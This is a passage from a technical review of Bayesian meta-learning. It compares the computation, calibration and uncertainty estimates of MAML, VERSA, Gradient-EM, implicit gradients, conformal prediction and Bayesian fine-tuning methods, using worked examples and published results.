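Kim and colleagues say that the time and memory Bayesian MAML needs are proportional to the number of particles, M. Ravi and Beatson agree about the memory but say the computation is quadratic in M. Zou and Lu (2020), in *Gradient-EM Bayesian Meta-learning*, also say the extra computation is of order M². They disagree because they count different parts of the same update. Each step computes M gradients, one per particle, and then M² kernel terms, because every particle takes a weighted sum over all M particles.

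In a convolutional network, the gradients take far more computation than the kernel terms. Each gradient uses every weight thousands of times because the filters slide across the whole image, whereas a kernel term uses each weight only about three times, in the distance between two particles, the weighted gradient and the repulsion.

Kim and colleagues' image network has five convolutional layers with 64 filters each. If the filters are 3 × 3 and the image halves in size after every layer, which would give the 256 outputs they report, one image takes about 98 million multiplications. A gradient on five images then takes about 1.5 billion, or nearly 10,000 per weight. With ten complete particles, the kernel terms would add 30 multiplications per weight to each particle's update, an increase of 0.3%. They would need as many multiplications as the gradient at roughly 3,000 particles. For any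 ensemble that is practical on such a network, computation therefore grows linearly with the number of particles, as Kim and colleagues say.

Zou and Lu's plot of computing time and memory omits Bayesian MAML because its values were beyond the range of the axes. Computing M full gradients per step could explain this even without the quadratic term.

### Sharing features among particles

Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra memory in their image experiments by sharing one feature extractor among the particles. Each particle had its own final layer, with 256 inputs and five outputs, or 1,285 weights including biases. Under the same assumptions, the extractor has about 150,000 weights, so ten particles need 8% more memory than a single network instead of ten times as much.

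Adaptation doesn't change the extractor, so the learner can run the support images through it once and then work with 256 numbers per image. Here the quadratic part outweighs the linear part, because the kernel terms for ten particles use each classifier weight 30 times, while a gradient on five images uses it only about ten times. But the whole step takes about half a million multiplications, roughly a thousandth of the number needed to run the five images through the extractor.

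Prediction takes even less computation. Computing the features of a query image takes 98 million multiplications, and applying ten classifiers to them takes 12,800 more. Averaging over ten models therefore adds almost no computation, as in VERSA, which also samples only the classifier's weights. This depends on treating the features as known, so a method that samples the whole network cannot avoid the extra computation.

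In their image experiments, Kim and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for meta-training by using only one query image per class, which improved the performance of all their models. They measured the chaser loss as a distance between weights partly because comparing predictions would have required another forward pass.

### Measured times

Grant and colleagues meta-trained LLAMA on one TITAN Xp GPU in 2018, which took nine hours, compared with five for MAML. Over 60,000 iterations, LLAMA took 0.54 seconds per iteration and MAML took 0.30, and the difference comes from the curvature term. On a new task, the tested version of LLAMA takes the same gradient steps as MAML and predicts from a single set of weights, so its inference is no slower. Spread over a million tasks, the four extra hours of training add 14 milliseconds per task. A version that used LLAMA's Gaussian for prediction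 would also have to compute the curvature on every new task and make several forward passes per query.

The nine hours are for a single run, and cross-validating the weight on the curvature term requires several. Such tuning can take far longer than the final training. Fifty, Leskovec and Thrun (2023) report in *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* that tuning MHNfs, a method for predicting molecular properties, took 15,000 hours on A100 GPUs. They left MHNfs out of their comparison because it was too complex to adapt to their experiments.

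Also in 2018, Gordon and colleagues timed adaptation and prediction together. On a Tesla P100 GPU, VERSA took 53.5 seconds to evaluate 1,000 5-way, 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, while MAML took 302.9 seconds. VERSA was 4.26 percentage points more accurate.

A rough count gives a similar ratio. For a task with 25 support images and 75 query images, VERSA passes each of the 100 images through the feature extractor once. MAML with five steps, the number Gordon and colleagues cite for this benchmark, needs 25 × 3 × 5 = 375 passes for adaptation and 75 for prediction, or 4.5 times as many as VERSA. With ten steps it would need 8.3 times as many. The measured ratio of 5.7 is between the two.

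This comparison shows that a method that returns a distribution can be faster than one that returns a single model, because leaving out the gradient steps saves more time than sampling adds. It does not measure the extra computation needed to represent uncertainty, because MAML is not Bayesian. Measuring that would require comparing VERSA with the same network trained to output a single set of classifier weights. The difference would probably be slight, because VERSA samples only a small final layer.

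The test also doesn't compare VERSA's speed with that of other Bayesian methods. PLATIPUS should be slower than MAML because it adapts several models. But Bayesian MAML with shared features adapts only the final layer and needs to pass the support images through the feature extractor only once, so it might be nearly as fast as VERSA.

The P100 dates from 2016, and newer processors would shorten both times. The 2026 timings, such as the one to two seconds per patient for Hoffmann and Klein's Laplace step, come from very different models, so they cannot be ranked against the image results. But a doctor reading a brain scan can easily wait one or two seconds.

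### One task with billions of predictions

In drug discovery, the number of queries can be so large that the time spent adapting hardly matters. Fifty and colleagues describe a search for small molecules that inhibit a particular protein. Laboratories typically have tens or hundreds of measurements for such a target, which form the support set, while the libraries to be screened hold on the order of a billion molecules. Fifty and colleagues estimate that computing one extra kind of molecular description makes the search about 1.5 times slower. They warn that this could turn weeks of processing into months on a library of nine billion molecules.

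If a prediction takes one millisecond on a single processor, nine billion predictions take 104 days. Making each prediction take 50% longer adds 52 days, and averaging ten full networks extends the search to nearly three years. An hour of adaptation would make no noticeable difference to the total.

In this setting, MAML's gradient steps are no longer a disadvantage, because the adapted model is an ordinary network that makes one pass per molecule without the support set. CAMP, the method of Fifty and colleagues, requires no gradient steps on a new task. It is a transformer with about 100 million parameters that takes the labelled molecules and one query molecule as a single sequence. CAMP can store the initial encoding of each labelled molecule, but it must recompute the later representations for every query because they depend on the query. With 64 labelled molecules, the transformer therefore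 processes 65 vectors per prediction, while an adapted network processes only the query.

Fifty and colleagues nevertheless describe CAMP as fast enough for screening. A GPU can process the 65 vectors in parallel, so the difference in running time should be smaller than the difference in computation. If the labelled examples never attend to the query, a transformer can compute their representations once and reuse them for every query.

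The P100 test and the screening problem thus favour different designs. Replacing gradient steps with a single forward pass is a large advantage when each task has 75 queries. With a billion queries, computing time depends mainly on how much of the model has to run again for each one.

### Gradient-EM

The outer gradient of MAML and most of its Bayesian variants passes back through every inner step, so the time and memory for meta-training grow in proportion to the number of inner steps, K. According to *Scalable Bayesian Meta-Learning through Generalized Implicit Gradients*, a forward step typically takes about a fifth of the time and half the memory of a backward step.

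Zou and Lu avoid the backward path with an identity for the gradient of the log-evidence. If the prior p(φ | θ) depends on θ and the likelihood does not, then

∇θ log p(D | θ) = (1 / p(D | θ)) ∫ p(D | φ) ∇θ p(φ | θ) dφ

Writing ∇θ p(φ | θ) as p(φ | θ) ∇θ log p(φ | θ) and applying Bayes' rule turns the right-hand side into an average over the posterior:

∇θ log p(D | θ) = E[∇θ log p(φ | θ)], with φ drawn from p(φ | D, θ)

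The learner needs the posterior but not the steps used to compute it. For a Gaussian prior with mean m and variance v, the gradient with respect to m is (posterior mean − m) / v. In the five-observation example, this is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, which matches the result of differentiating the evidence directly.

To train for prediction on a query set, Zou and Lu use the identity log p(Q | S) = log p(S, Q) − log p(S). The gradient is the difference between two posterior means, divided by v. With the five query observations from the chaser-loss example, which add up to 9, the gradient is 15/11 − 1 = 0.36. The positive sign means the prior mean should rise, because the query observations were higher than predicted from the support set.

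Memory no longer grows with the number of inner steps, and the inner optimiser can be any algorithm that produces a posterior. Zou and Lu used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, for images. But each training task needs two inner optimisations, one on the support set and one on the support and query sets together. The identity is also exact only for the true posterior. If the inner optimisation in the five-observation example stopped at 0.6 instead of 1, the estimated gradient of the log-evidence would also be 0.6. Zou and Lu prove that the error is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors.

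Their method reached 50.03% ± 1.63 on 1-shot miniImageNet, slightly above the published figure for MAML, so the shortcut did not visibly reduce accuracy. They measured time and memory on a Tesla P40 GPU but reported the results only as a plot. Memory use stayed constant as the number of inner steps increased, whereas it grew linearly for MAML and amortised Bayesian meta-learning. Computing time increased, but more slowly than for those two methods.

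### Implicit gradients

Implicit differentiation also removes the backward path, using the condition that defines a minimum. Suppose φ* minimises the support loss L(φ) plus the penalty (φ − m)² / 2v from a Gaussian prior. The slope is zero there:

L′(φ*) + (φ* − m) / v = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to m shows how far the minimum moves when the prior mean moves:

dφ*/dm = 1 / (1 + v L″(φ*))

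In the five-observation example, L″ = 5 and v = 1, so the result is 1/6. Raising the prior mean by 0.6 would raise the posterior mean by 0.1.

For a network, L″ is a matrix too large to invert. The 2023 paper on implicit gradients instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves the linear equations with a fixed number of matrix-vector products. Each product takes about as much time as backpropagating through one inner step. The paper extends iMAML, an earlier method whose prior had the same fixed variance for every weight, to priors with a learned mean and variance for each weight.

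With five conjugate gradient steps, iMAML took about as long to compute the outer gradient on 1-shot miniImageNet as MAML took to backpropagate through five inner steps, so it saves no time for a learner that takes only five. MAML's computing time grew linearly up to 30 inner steps, while iMAML's stayed the same and its memory use was nearly constant. The paper reports savings of up to a factor of ten when there are many inner steps. The Bayesian methods took about twice as much time and memory as MAML and iMAML because they learn two numbers per weight instead of one.

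These comparisons exclude the forward steps, which both methods need. If a forward step takes a fifth as long as a backward step, 30 inner steps take 6 + 30 = 36 units with ordinary differentiation and 6 + 5 = 11 with the implicit method, where one unit is the time for a backward step. The implicit method would then make meta-training about 3.3 times faster, compared with 6 times for the backward pass alone.

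The accuracy of the gradient also depends on the number of inner steps. On synthetic linear regression, ordinary differentiation was more accurate up to five steps, and the implicit method was more accurate beyond that. This is expected because the implicit method's formula assumes that the optimisation has reached a minimum.

Gradient-EM and implicit differentiation reduce the resources needed for meta-training, but they don't make inference faster for the user, because a new task still takes the usual gradient steps. Adaptation can even become slower if a designer uses the savings to add more steps. In the 5-shot test, the implicit method's accuracy was 63.2% with five steps and 64.0% with either 10 or 15. Its negative log-likelihood fell from 0.965 to 0.947 and then 0.943. All these differences are within the error bars, but a learner that takes as many steps on a new task as it did in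 meta-training would need up to three times as many each time.

### Adapting while a car is moving

Some systems have to adapt and predict continuously, and physical conditions limit how long each prediction can take. Kalaria, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Agile Mobility with Rapid Online Adaptation via Meta-learning and Uncertainty-aware MPPI*, built one for small racing vehicles, which can face changes in their tyres and the road surface during a drive. They used MAML to pre-train a network on about ten million simulated data points, fine-tuned it on about 300 from the vehicle at hand, and then kept updating it by gradient descent as the vehicle drove. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of such networks.

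In each control cycle, the controller generates many random sequences of steering and throttle commands, uses the learned model to predict where each would take the car, and averages the commands, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes. With 1,000 sequences of 20 time steps and five networks, for example, a single cycle would need 100,000 predictions. The controller can simulate the sequences in parallel, but it must predict the 20 time steps in order, so prediction time limits how often the car can correct its course.

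Kalaria and colleagues accounted for uncertainty without extra simulations by penalising each sequence for the variance among the networks. An existing approach simulates each sequence several times and plans for the worst result, which multiplies this work.

They compared several versions on a simulated oval track, with ten runs each:

| Controller | Average distance from the intended path |
|---|---|
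| Correct physical parameters, delay ignored | 0.94 m |
| Online adaptation from random weights | 1.03 m |
| Meta-learned start, no uncertainty | 0.33 m |
| Ordinary pre-training, with uncertainty | 0.25 m |
| Meta-learned start, with uncertainty | 0.22 m |
| Physical model with adapted parameters | 0.14 m |

The car averaged about 2.2 metres per second, so it travelled about 22 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, which equals the best learned controller's average error. A full-sized racing car at 60 metres per second would travel six metres in the same time. The controller in the first row used the car's exact physical parameters but assumed that commands took effect immediately, and its error was more than four times that of the best learned controller. A constant delay is less harmful than an unpredictable one because a model can learn to predict it. Kalaria and colleagues therefore included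 random delays in the simulated training tasks.

Adaptation can be delayed more safely than prediction, because the controller can continue with slightly outdated weights if an update is late, whereas a late prediction leaves the car without a new command. But updates still have to keep up with changing conditions. Each update uses a gradient computed on a buffer of recent observations, and Kalaria and colleagues note that the buffer must be small enough for training to run in real time.

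With a small buffer, the model loses what it learned from older data. On the oval, recent data came only from left turns, and the version without uncertainty sometimes predicted that steering right would produce a fast turn in the desired direction. It then steered right and went off the path. Using disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty made such commands less likely, and the average error fell from 0.33 to 0.22 metres. Estimating uncertainty added computation to every cycle, but it offset some of the harm caused by the time limit.

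The physical model was still the most accurate, although Kalaria and colleagues point out that such models take much more engineering for each type of vehicle. Exact inference in the last layer, as in ALPaCA, would be another way to meet the deadline. Its update takes the same small number of multiplications for every observation, so its running time is easy to guarantee. The fixed features would still have to suit the new vehicle.

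## Whether a full posterior improves the uncertainty

A posterior is worth the extra computation only if it gives better uncertainty estimates than methods that need less. Sceptics can point to two such methods, both of which work with an ordinary network that has only one set of weights. Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's probabilities with one number, and conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

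### Rescaling the outputs

A classifier gives each class c a score z_c and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a positive number T:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T)

Raising T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If one of five classes has a score of 3 and the others have 0, its probability is 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.53 at T = 2. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Fitting T means minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation examples, which takes very little computation.

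In the MetaQDA tests on the larger image network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error far more than the full posterior did. Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence with a single number, which can remove much of the error because a network is often overconfident by about the same amount on all inputs.

A few-shot task has no spare examples for validation, and fitting T on the support set fails because an adapted network usually classifies its own support images correctly. When it does, lowering T always reduces the loss, so the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 1.

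The alternative is to fit T on other tasks, which corrects the average error but not the differences between tasks. Suppose a classifier makes every prediction with confidence 0.7, but is right 90% of the time in half the tasks and 50% of the time in the rest. Its calibration error is zero when all the tasks are pooled, but 0.2 within each task. No single T can correct both kinds of task, but a posterior could, because its width can vary with the support set.

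### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as −log p(y | x). For a target error rate α, it uses n labelled examples that played no part in training:

1. Compute the score of the correct label for each example.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

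The returned set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only that the examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong, but the sets will then be large.

With few calibration examples, the threshold may not exist. If α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of these examples, the required position is beyond the last score, so the method has to return every possible label. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 examples. The five images of a 5-way 1-shot task could support a guarantee of at most 83%, even if none of them were needed for training.

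In the five-observation example, a sixth observation is equally likely to take any of six ranks, so it falls between the smallest and largest of the first five, 0.2 and 2.4, with probability 4/6. No bounded conformal interval can guarantee more than 5/6 coverage. With a prior and a noise model, the Bayesian predictive distribution is N(1, 7/6), which gives a 95% interval from −1.12 to 3.12, but that interval is correct only if the prior and the noise model are.

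### Borrowing examples from other tasks

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) uses earlier tasks to make the sets smaller. For images, the score is the distance between a query and the average of a class's support images, in features learned by meta-training. A second network, trained on earlier tasks, predicts the threshold from the support examples' scores, each computed with that example left out. The method then uses a further group of calibration tasks to correct for the network's errors.

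They tested the method with ten classes and 16 examples of each, on miniImageNet and on sentences that express a relation between two entities. The table gives the average number of labels returned. Ordinary conformal prediction used the same learned scores.

| Target coverage | Images, ordinary | Images, meta-learned | Relations, ordinary | Relations, meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 | 10.00 | 1.65 |
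| 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

The ordinary method returned all ten classes at 95% because it set a separate threshold for each class, and sixteen examples cannot support an error rate below 1/17, or 5.9%. At the 90% target it covered 94% of the correct labels, and the excess accounts for some of the difference in set size. A simpler rule, adding the most probable labels until their probabilities summed to at least 95%, returned 4.38 labels per image and covered 97%. This rule does not guarantee coverage, but its sets were not much larger.

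The guarantee of Fisch and colleagues holds on average over tasks. Coverage could be 99% in half the tasks and 91% in the others, the same weakness as a shared temperature. A 95% target also needs at least 19 calibration tasks, a minimum like the earlier one on the number of examples.

Park, Cohen and Simeone (2022), in *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction*, obtained a guarantee for each task separately. Their method, meta-XB, leaves out each support example in turn, adapts a network to the rest and scores the missing example, so every example is used for both training and calibration. Meta-training chooses starting weights that make the prediction sets small, using smooth approximations to the sorting and counting steps. This doesn't break the guarantee, which holds for any starting weights fixed before the new task arrives.

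With N examples, the error rate still cannot be below 1/(N + 1). Park and colleagues used the lowest possible values, 10% with nine examples and 20% with four. In a synthetic problem with five classes, meta-XB returned sets of about three labels on average after 100 training tasks, while the version without meta-learning returned sets of more than four. A set of three out of five labels is valid but not very informative. With 80 or more examples per task, meta-learning no longer helped.

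In tests on radio signals and miniImageNet, a meta-learned method with only the average guarantee missed the target on some individual tasks, but meta-XB met it. However, meta-XB requires substantial computation because nine examples require nine adapted networks, and each query must pass through all of them, as in an ensemble of nine. Splitting the examples into three groups instead of nine would save computation but raise the lowest possible error rate from 10% to 27%.

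Even a coverage guarantee for each task is an average over that task's inputs, so coverage can be too low for some kinds of input and too high for others. In the synthetic test, scores that adapt to the input reduced this problem but made the prediction sets larger.

Conformal prediction can also compute its scores from a Bayesian model's probabilities. But neither a prediction set nor temperature scaling provides complete alternative models, such as the competing rules PLATIPUS sampled in the face-attribute test. The conformal guarantee also does not generally hold when the learner chooses its own examples, because those examples are no longer exchangeable with future ones.

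### Calibration against MAML

The main comparisons of Bayesian meta-learners with MAML date from 2018 to 2020 and use small networks, so their scores are now of historical interest. Ravi and Beatson found that amortised Bayesian meta-learning was better calibrated than MAML and PLATIPUS in three 1-shot tests, but less accurate in all three.

| 1-shot accuracy | MAML | PLATIPUS | Amortised Bayesian meta-learning |
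|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 classes | 51.6% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 36.2% | 36.6% | 35.7% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes | 47.0% | 47.8% | 45.0% |

The 95% error bars are about 0.5 points for the ten-class test and 0.6 to 0.75 points for the others, so the loss of accuracy is clear in every test except the ten-class one.

Averaging the predictions of ten draws tends to lower confidence, and so does raising the temperature. Ravi and Beatson did not include MAML with a fitted temperature, so their result does not show that better calibration requires a posterior. They also pooled predictions from many tasks before measuring calibration error. Overconfidence in one task can then cancel underconfidence in another, which hides the differences that a posterior for each task could correct.

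Nguyen and colleagues judged the same method less favourably. Their own method, VAMPIRE, uses the same kind of Gaussian prior and posterior, but its outer update optimises only the average log-likelihood of the query set, with no KL term and no support examples.

Nguyen and colleagues measured calibration on 15,504 miniImageNet tasks, one for every choice of five from the 20 test classes. VAMPIRE had lower expected and worst-case calibration errors than MAML, PLATIPUS, Bayesian MAML and amortised Bayesian meta-learning. In regression, VAMPIRE performed about as well as PLATIPUS. Amortised Bayesian meta-learning performed slightly worse than MAML, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it overfits because its outer loss includes the support set, which the model has already used to adapt.

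VAMPIRE also reached 51.54% ± 0.74 on 1-shot miniImageNet, above MAML's published 48.70% ± 1.84. So two methods with the same kind of posterior differed by more than six points in accuracy, one above MAML and one below. The training objective and implementation evidently matter at least as much as having a posterior.

Calibration comparisons are unusually sensitive to implementation because published accuracies can't be used for them. *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* extended the comparison to Gaussian-process classifiers and had to retrain every baseline, including Bayesian MAML and amortised Bayesian meta-learning. Other groups' results are also mixed. MAML was better calibrated than Bayesian MAML in the *PACOH* test on handwritten characters. It was also better calibrated than the Gaussian-process classifier of Patacchiola and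 colleagues on 1-shot bird images, once every method had a fitted temperature.

A full posterior can still help after temperature scaling. In MetaQDA, it kept a small advantage over using only the most probable values. This comparison is fairer than most because both versions use the same features, prior and rescaling.

### The wheel bandit

Uncertainty may be more useful for choosing actions than for labelling images. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees an input, picks an action and receives a reward for that action only. Ravi and Beatson used a synthetic version, the wheel bandit, in which each input is a point in a circle of radius 1. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. Each of the other four gives about 50 for points in its own quarter of the circle that are further than δ from the centre, and about 1 everywhere else.

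Larger values of δ make the large rewards rarer. The share of points where one is available is 1 − δ², which is 75% at δ = 0.5 but only 2% at δ = 0.99. At the hardest setting, 2,000 steps therefore include about 40 such points.

Amortised Bayesian meta-learning chose its actions by Thompson sampling. The learner draws one model from the posterior, takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model, and updates the posterior with the reward it receives. While the posterior is wide, different draws lead to different actions, so the learner explores. MAML, which has no posterior, always took the action with the highest predicted reward. The table gives the total regret (the reward lost compared with perfect choices) as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

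| Steps and method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, MAML | 1.79 | 2.10 | 6.08 | 16.80 | 55.53 |
| 2,000, amortised Bayesian | 1.36 | 1.59 | 3.51 | 7.21 | 35.04 |
| 80,000, MAML | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 2.10 | 9.81 |
| 80,000, amortised Bayesian | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 4.66 |
| 80,000, Neural Linear | 0.95 | 1.60 | 4.65 | 9.56 | 49.63 |

The Bayesian learner did better everywhere except at the easiest setting with 80,000 steps, where MAML was slightly ahead. The Bayesian learner's advantage at the hardest setting was far larger than the standard errors of about two points.

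This is good evidence for the complete system, but the experiment tests the posterior and the exploration rule together. A comparison with either a greedy version of the Bayesian learner or an ensemble of MAML models using Thompson sampling would have separated their effects.

Greedy choice is not an obvious handicap here either. If δ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a point at distance r from the centre offers the large reward with probability r. The risky action then has the higher expected reward at almost every point, because it only needs 49r to be more than 0.2. A greedy learner with accurate expectations would therefore try the risky actions early and find the boundary. MAML's poor results at high δ may come partly from inaccurate predictions of the average reward, not just from the lack of a posterior.

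Neural Linear, which applies Bayesian linear regression to a network's features, also used Thompson sampling but had no meta-training. At the hardest setting, its regret was five times that of greedy MAML. Meta-training on similar problems thus helped more than a posterior alone, though methods with both did best.

### Down-weighted Bayesian terms

Several Bayesian meta-learners work well only after their designers reduce the weight on the terms that make them Bayesian. The weight was 10⁻⁶ for LLAMA's curvature term, 0.05 or 0.15 for PLATIPUS's KL term on the face photographs, and 10⁻⁸ for ABMLL's KL term. Ravi and Beatson also reduced theirs but do not state by how much.

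For a variational posterior, the effect has a simple form. Multiplying the KL term by β changes the best possible q from the prior times the likelihood to

q(φ) ∝ p(φ | θ) · p(S | φ)^(1/β)

This is the posterior the learner would have if it had seen every example 1/β times. With β = 0.1, the five observations count as fifty, so the variance falls to 0.020 and the posterior mean rises from 1 to 60/51, or about 1.18. The 95% interval for the unknown mean then runs from 0.90 to 1.45, but under the original model the unknown mean has only a 46% chance of falling in that interval.

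The weight's effect depends on where it is applied. In LLAMA and PLATIPUS, it affects only the result of meta-training. In amortised Bayesian meta-learning, the inner steps produce the posterior used for prediction, so the weight directly changes the uncertainty the user sees.

The reduction has a practical reason. A classifier that guesses evenly among five classes has a total loss of 5 ln 5, about 8, on five support images. Adaptation can reduce the loss by at most that amount, so it is worthwhile only if the KL term is smaller. If all 33,000 weights of Ravi and Beatson's image network shared the change equally, each could move by only about 2% of its prior standard deviation, even if the variances stayed the same. The full penalty can therefore leave the posterior too close to the prior, which is the underfitting that Gordon and colleagues found with variational inference.

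The theoretical defence of β is that Bayes' rule is optimal only for a correct model. Park and colleagues cite evidence that Bayesian learning can generalise poorly when the assumed prior or likelihood cannot express how the data arose, and that giving one or both of them less weight helps. In this view, β compensates for a known error, the assumption that a network's weights are independent Gaussians, and the result is a generalised form of Bayesian inference.

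This defence is weaker in meta-learning than elsewhere, because learning the prior from many tasks is supposed to correct a bad prior. Park and colleagues themselves list Bayesian meta-learning as a remedy. But learning the prior cannot correct the assumption that the weights are independent, or a likelihood of the wrong form.

A method with a small β can still learn a prior from many tasks and average over several models. But the width of its posterior no longer follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, so only testing can show whether its 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. If designers choose β by performance on validation tasks, β also acts much like a temperature, so a fair comparison would be with MAML using a temperature fitted on the same tasks. Neither Ravi and Beatson nor Nguyen and colleagues included this comparison.

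### A proof for linear regression

Chen and Chen (2022), in *Is Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta Learning Better than Model-Agnostic Meta Learning, Provably?*, answer yes for linear regression. They compare MAML with one gradient step against an exact Gaussian posterior by their expected squared error on new tasks. They split this error into the part that would remain with perfect knowledge of the task family and the part due to a finite sample of tasks and data.

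To illustrate the part that remains, suppose a task has a single weight, unlimited support data and inputs of variance λ. One step of size α leaves a fraction 1 − αλ of the distance between the starting weight and the correct one. The posterior mean leaves γ/(γ + λ), where γ is the strength of the prior. Their simulations used α = 0.7, γ = 0.1 and values of λ from 0.1 to 2. When λ is 0.1, the single step leaves 93% of the distance and the posterior mean leaves 50%. When λ is 2, the step overshoots by 40% of the distance, while the posterior mean leaves 5%.

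Chen and Chen prove that, whatever step size MAML uses, some γ gives the Bayesian method a lower error. The proof assumes that MAML has some error even at its best step size, which would not hold if one step size suited every task perfectly.

This result provides little evidence about the value of representing uncertainty. The advantage comes from solving each task fully instead of taking one step, so a method that returns only the most probable weights would share it. Chen and Chen acknowledge that their conclusions also apply, with small differences, to iMAML, which returns only those weights.

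The error from finite samples shrinks for both methods as the number of tasks grows. With d weights and N examples per task, both large, and d no larger than N, the best leading constant for this error is 1 + d/N for MAML and 1 for the Bayesian method. With half as many weights as examples, the constants are 1.5 and 1. In simulations, the Bayesian method's error stayed the same however the data were divided into support and query sets, while MAML's varied.

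On sine waves with a small neural network, the Bayesian method again had the lowest error, and its lead shrank as the number of tasks or points increased. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that MAML overfits when training tasks are scarce. But squared error measures how accurate the average prediction is, so neither the proof nor these simulations show that the posterior has the right width.

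Chen and Chen also cite a 35.2% relative gain in accuracy over MAML on tieredImageNet, a larger image benchmark, as evidence that Bayesian versions work well in practice. VAMPIRE scored 69.87% and MAML 51.67%. But Nguyen and colleagues gave VAMPIRE features from a pretrained residual network, and they label their results table as mixing different settings and architectures, so the gain cannot be credited to Bayesian inference.

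### Language and vision-language models

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, from June 2026, addresses the same question with much larger networks. It fine-tunes language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion. The posterior covers only the small low-rank matrices added to each model. The models are fine-tuned separately on each dataset, so there is no meta-learning, but the benchmark compares Bayesian methods directly with temperature scaling.

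Besides ensembles, Laplace approximations and dropout, the benchmark includes three recent methods. BLoB learns a Gaussian for every entry of one of the two low-rank matrices. ScalaBL learns a Gaussian over only eight numbers, placed between the two matrices, in each adapted layer. TFB adds as much random noise to a finished adapter as it can without noticeably raising the loss. The table gives results on difficult four-choice science questions for the two smallest language models.

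| Method | Accuracy, 0.6B | ECE, 0.6B | NLL, 0.6B | ECE, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1% | 0.363 | 3.96 | 0.200 |
| The same, with a fitted temperature | 60.1% | 0.084 | 1.06 | 0.064 |
| Ensemble of ten | 62.3% | 0.245 | 2.53 | 0.147 |
| Laplace | 58.3% | 0.057 | 1.03 | 0.183 |
| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| ScalaBL | 62.8% | 0.122 | 1.02 | 0.072 |
| TFB | 60.4% | 0.224 | 2.03 | 0.145 |

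Ordinary fine-tuning made the smaller model so overconfident that its NLL was far worse than the ln 4, or 1.39, it would have scored by assigning equal probability to all four options. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed about three quarters of the calibration error. BLoB reduced the error further on the smaller model, but temperature scaling had the lowest error on the larger one. For anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier, the benchmark recommends collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature.

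That advice assumes labels are available. In a test on Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, the training sets ranged from 160 to 10,234 examples. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning on the small sets, and the scores of all methods converged as the sets grew. The validation set used to fit the temperature had 30,164 examples throughout, 188 times the size of the smallest training set. Those examples could be used for training instead. The Bayesian methods that used no validation set were solving a harder problem, closer to few-shot learning.

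Most of the Bayesian methods are much slower at prediction than ordinary fine-tuning or temperature scaling, because they average ten forward passes through the whole model instead of running one. Peak memory is nearly the same, because the passes run one after another, except with the Laplace method, whose memory use grows steeply with the size of the model. These measurements come from the text-only models.

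One test of the vision-language models added noise to radiology images. Accuracy fell for every method, but models with ordinary fine-tuning still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while uncertainty rose with BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

The Bayesian methods had their clearest advantage in active learning. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas. The model started with ten labelled examples and selected ten more in each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a better NLL than the other methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. The benchmark suggests that Laplace did badly because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

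The Bayesian methods selected examples by disagreement, using the score

H[average prediction] − average of H[each model's prediction]

where H is entropy. If two models both give two labels equal probability, the score is zero, because a label would not tell them apart. If each is certain of a different label, the score is ln 2. This avoids a weakness of the active-learning test of Kim and colleagues, whose entropy rule could also select images that were ambiguous to every particle.

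Methods with a single set of weights cannot compute disagreement, so they used ordinary entropy. As in the wheel bandit, the methods being compared differ in both the model and the rule for acting on it. Also running the Bayesian methods with the entropy rule would show how much of the gain comes from choosing better examples and how much from learning more from the same examples.

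## Tasks unlike the training tasks

Most tests so far drew new tasks from the same family as the training tasks. A real task may have more examples, inputs outside the usual range or a different underlying mechanism. Advocates of gradient steps argue that they are safer in such cases, because later steps can correct earlier ones, while a forward pass applies a rule that meta-training has fixed. But both approaches depend on a prior learned from past tasks, and a few examples may not be enough to overcome a bad prior.

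### Ten observations instead of five

In the five-observation example, a linear inference network like the one in the VERSA experiments learns to multiply the sum of the observations by 1/6 and to output a variance of 1/6. Suppose a new task has ten observations that sum to 11. The exact posterior has precision 11, mean 11/11 = 1 and variance 1/11. The network trained on five observations outputs a mean of 11/6, or 1.83, which is far above even the observations' average of 1.1, and its variance is still 1/6. Its 95% interval runs from 1.03 to 2.63, but under the exact posterior the unknown mean has only a 46% chance of being in that range.

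Gradient descent can instead minimise an objective that includes the prior:

E(φ) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − φ)² + ½ φ²

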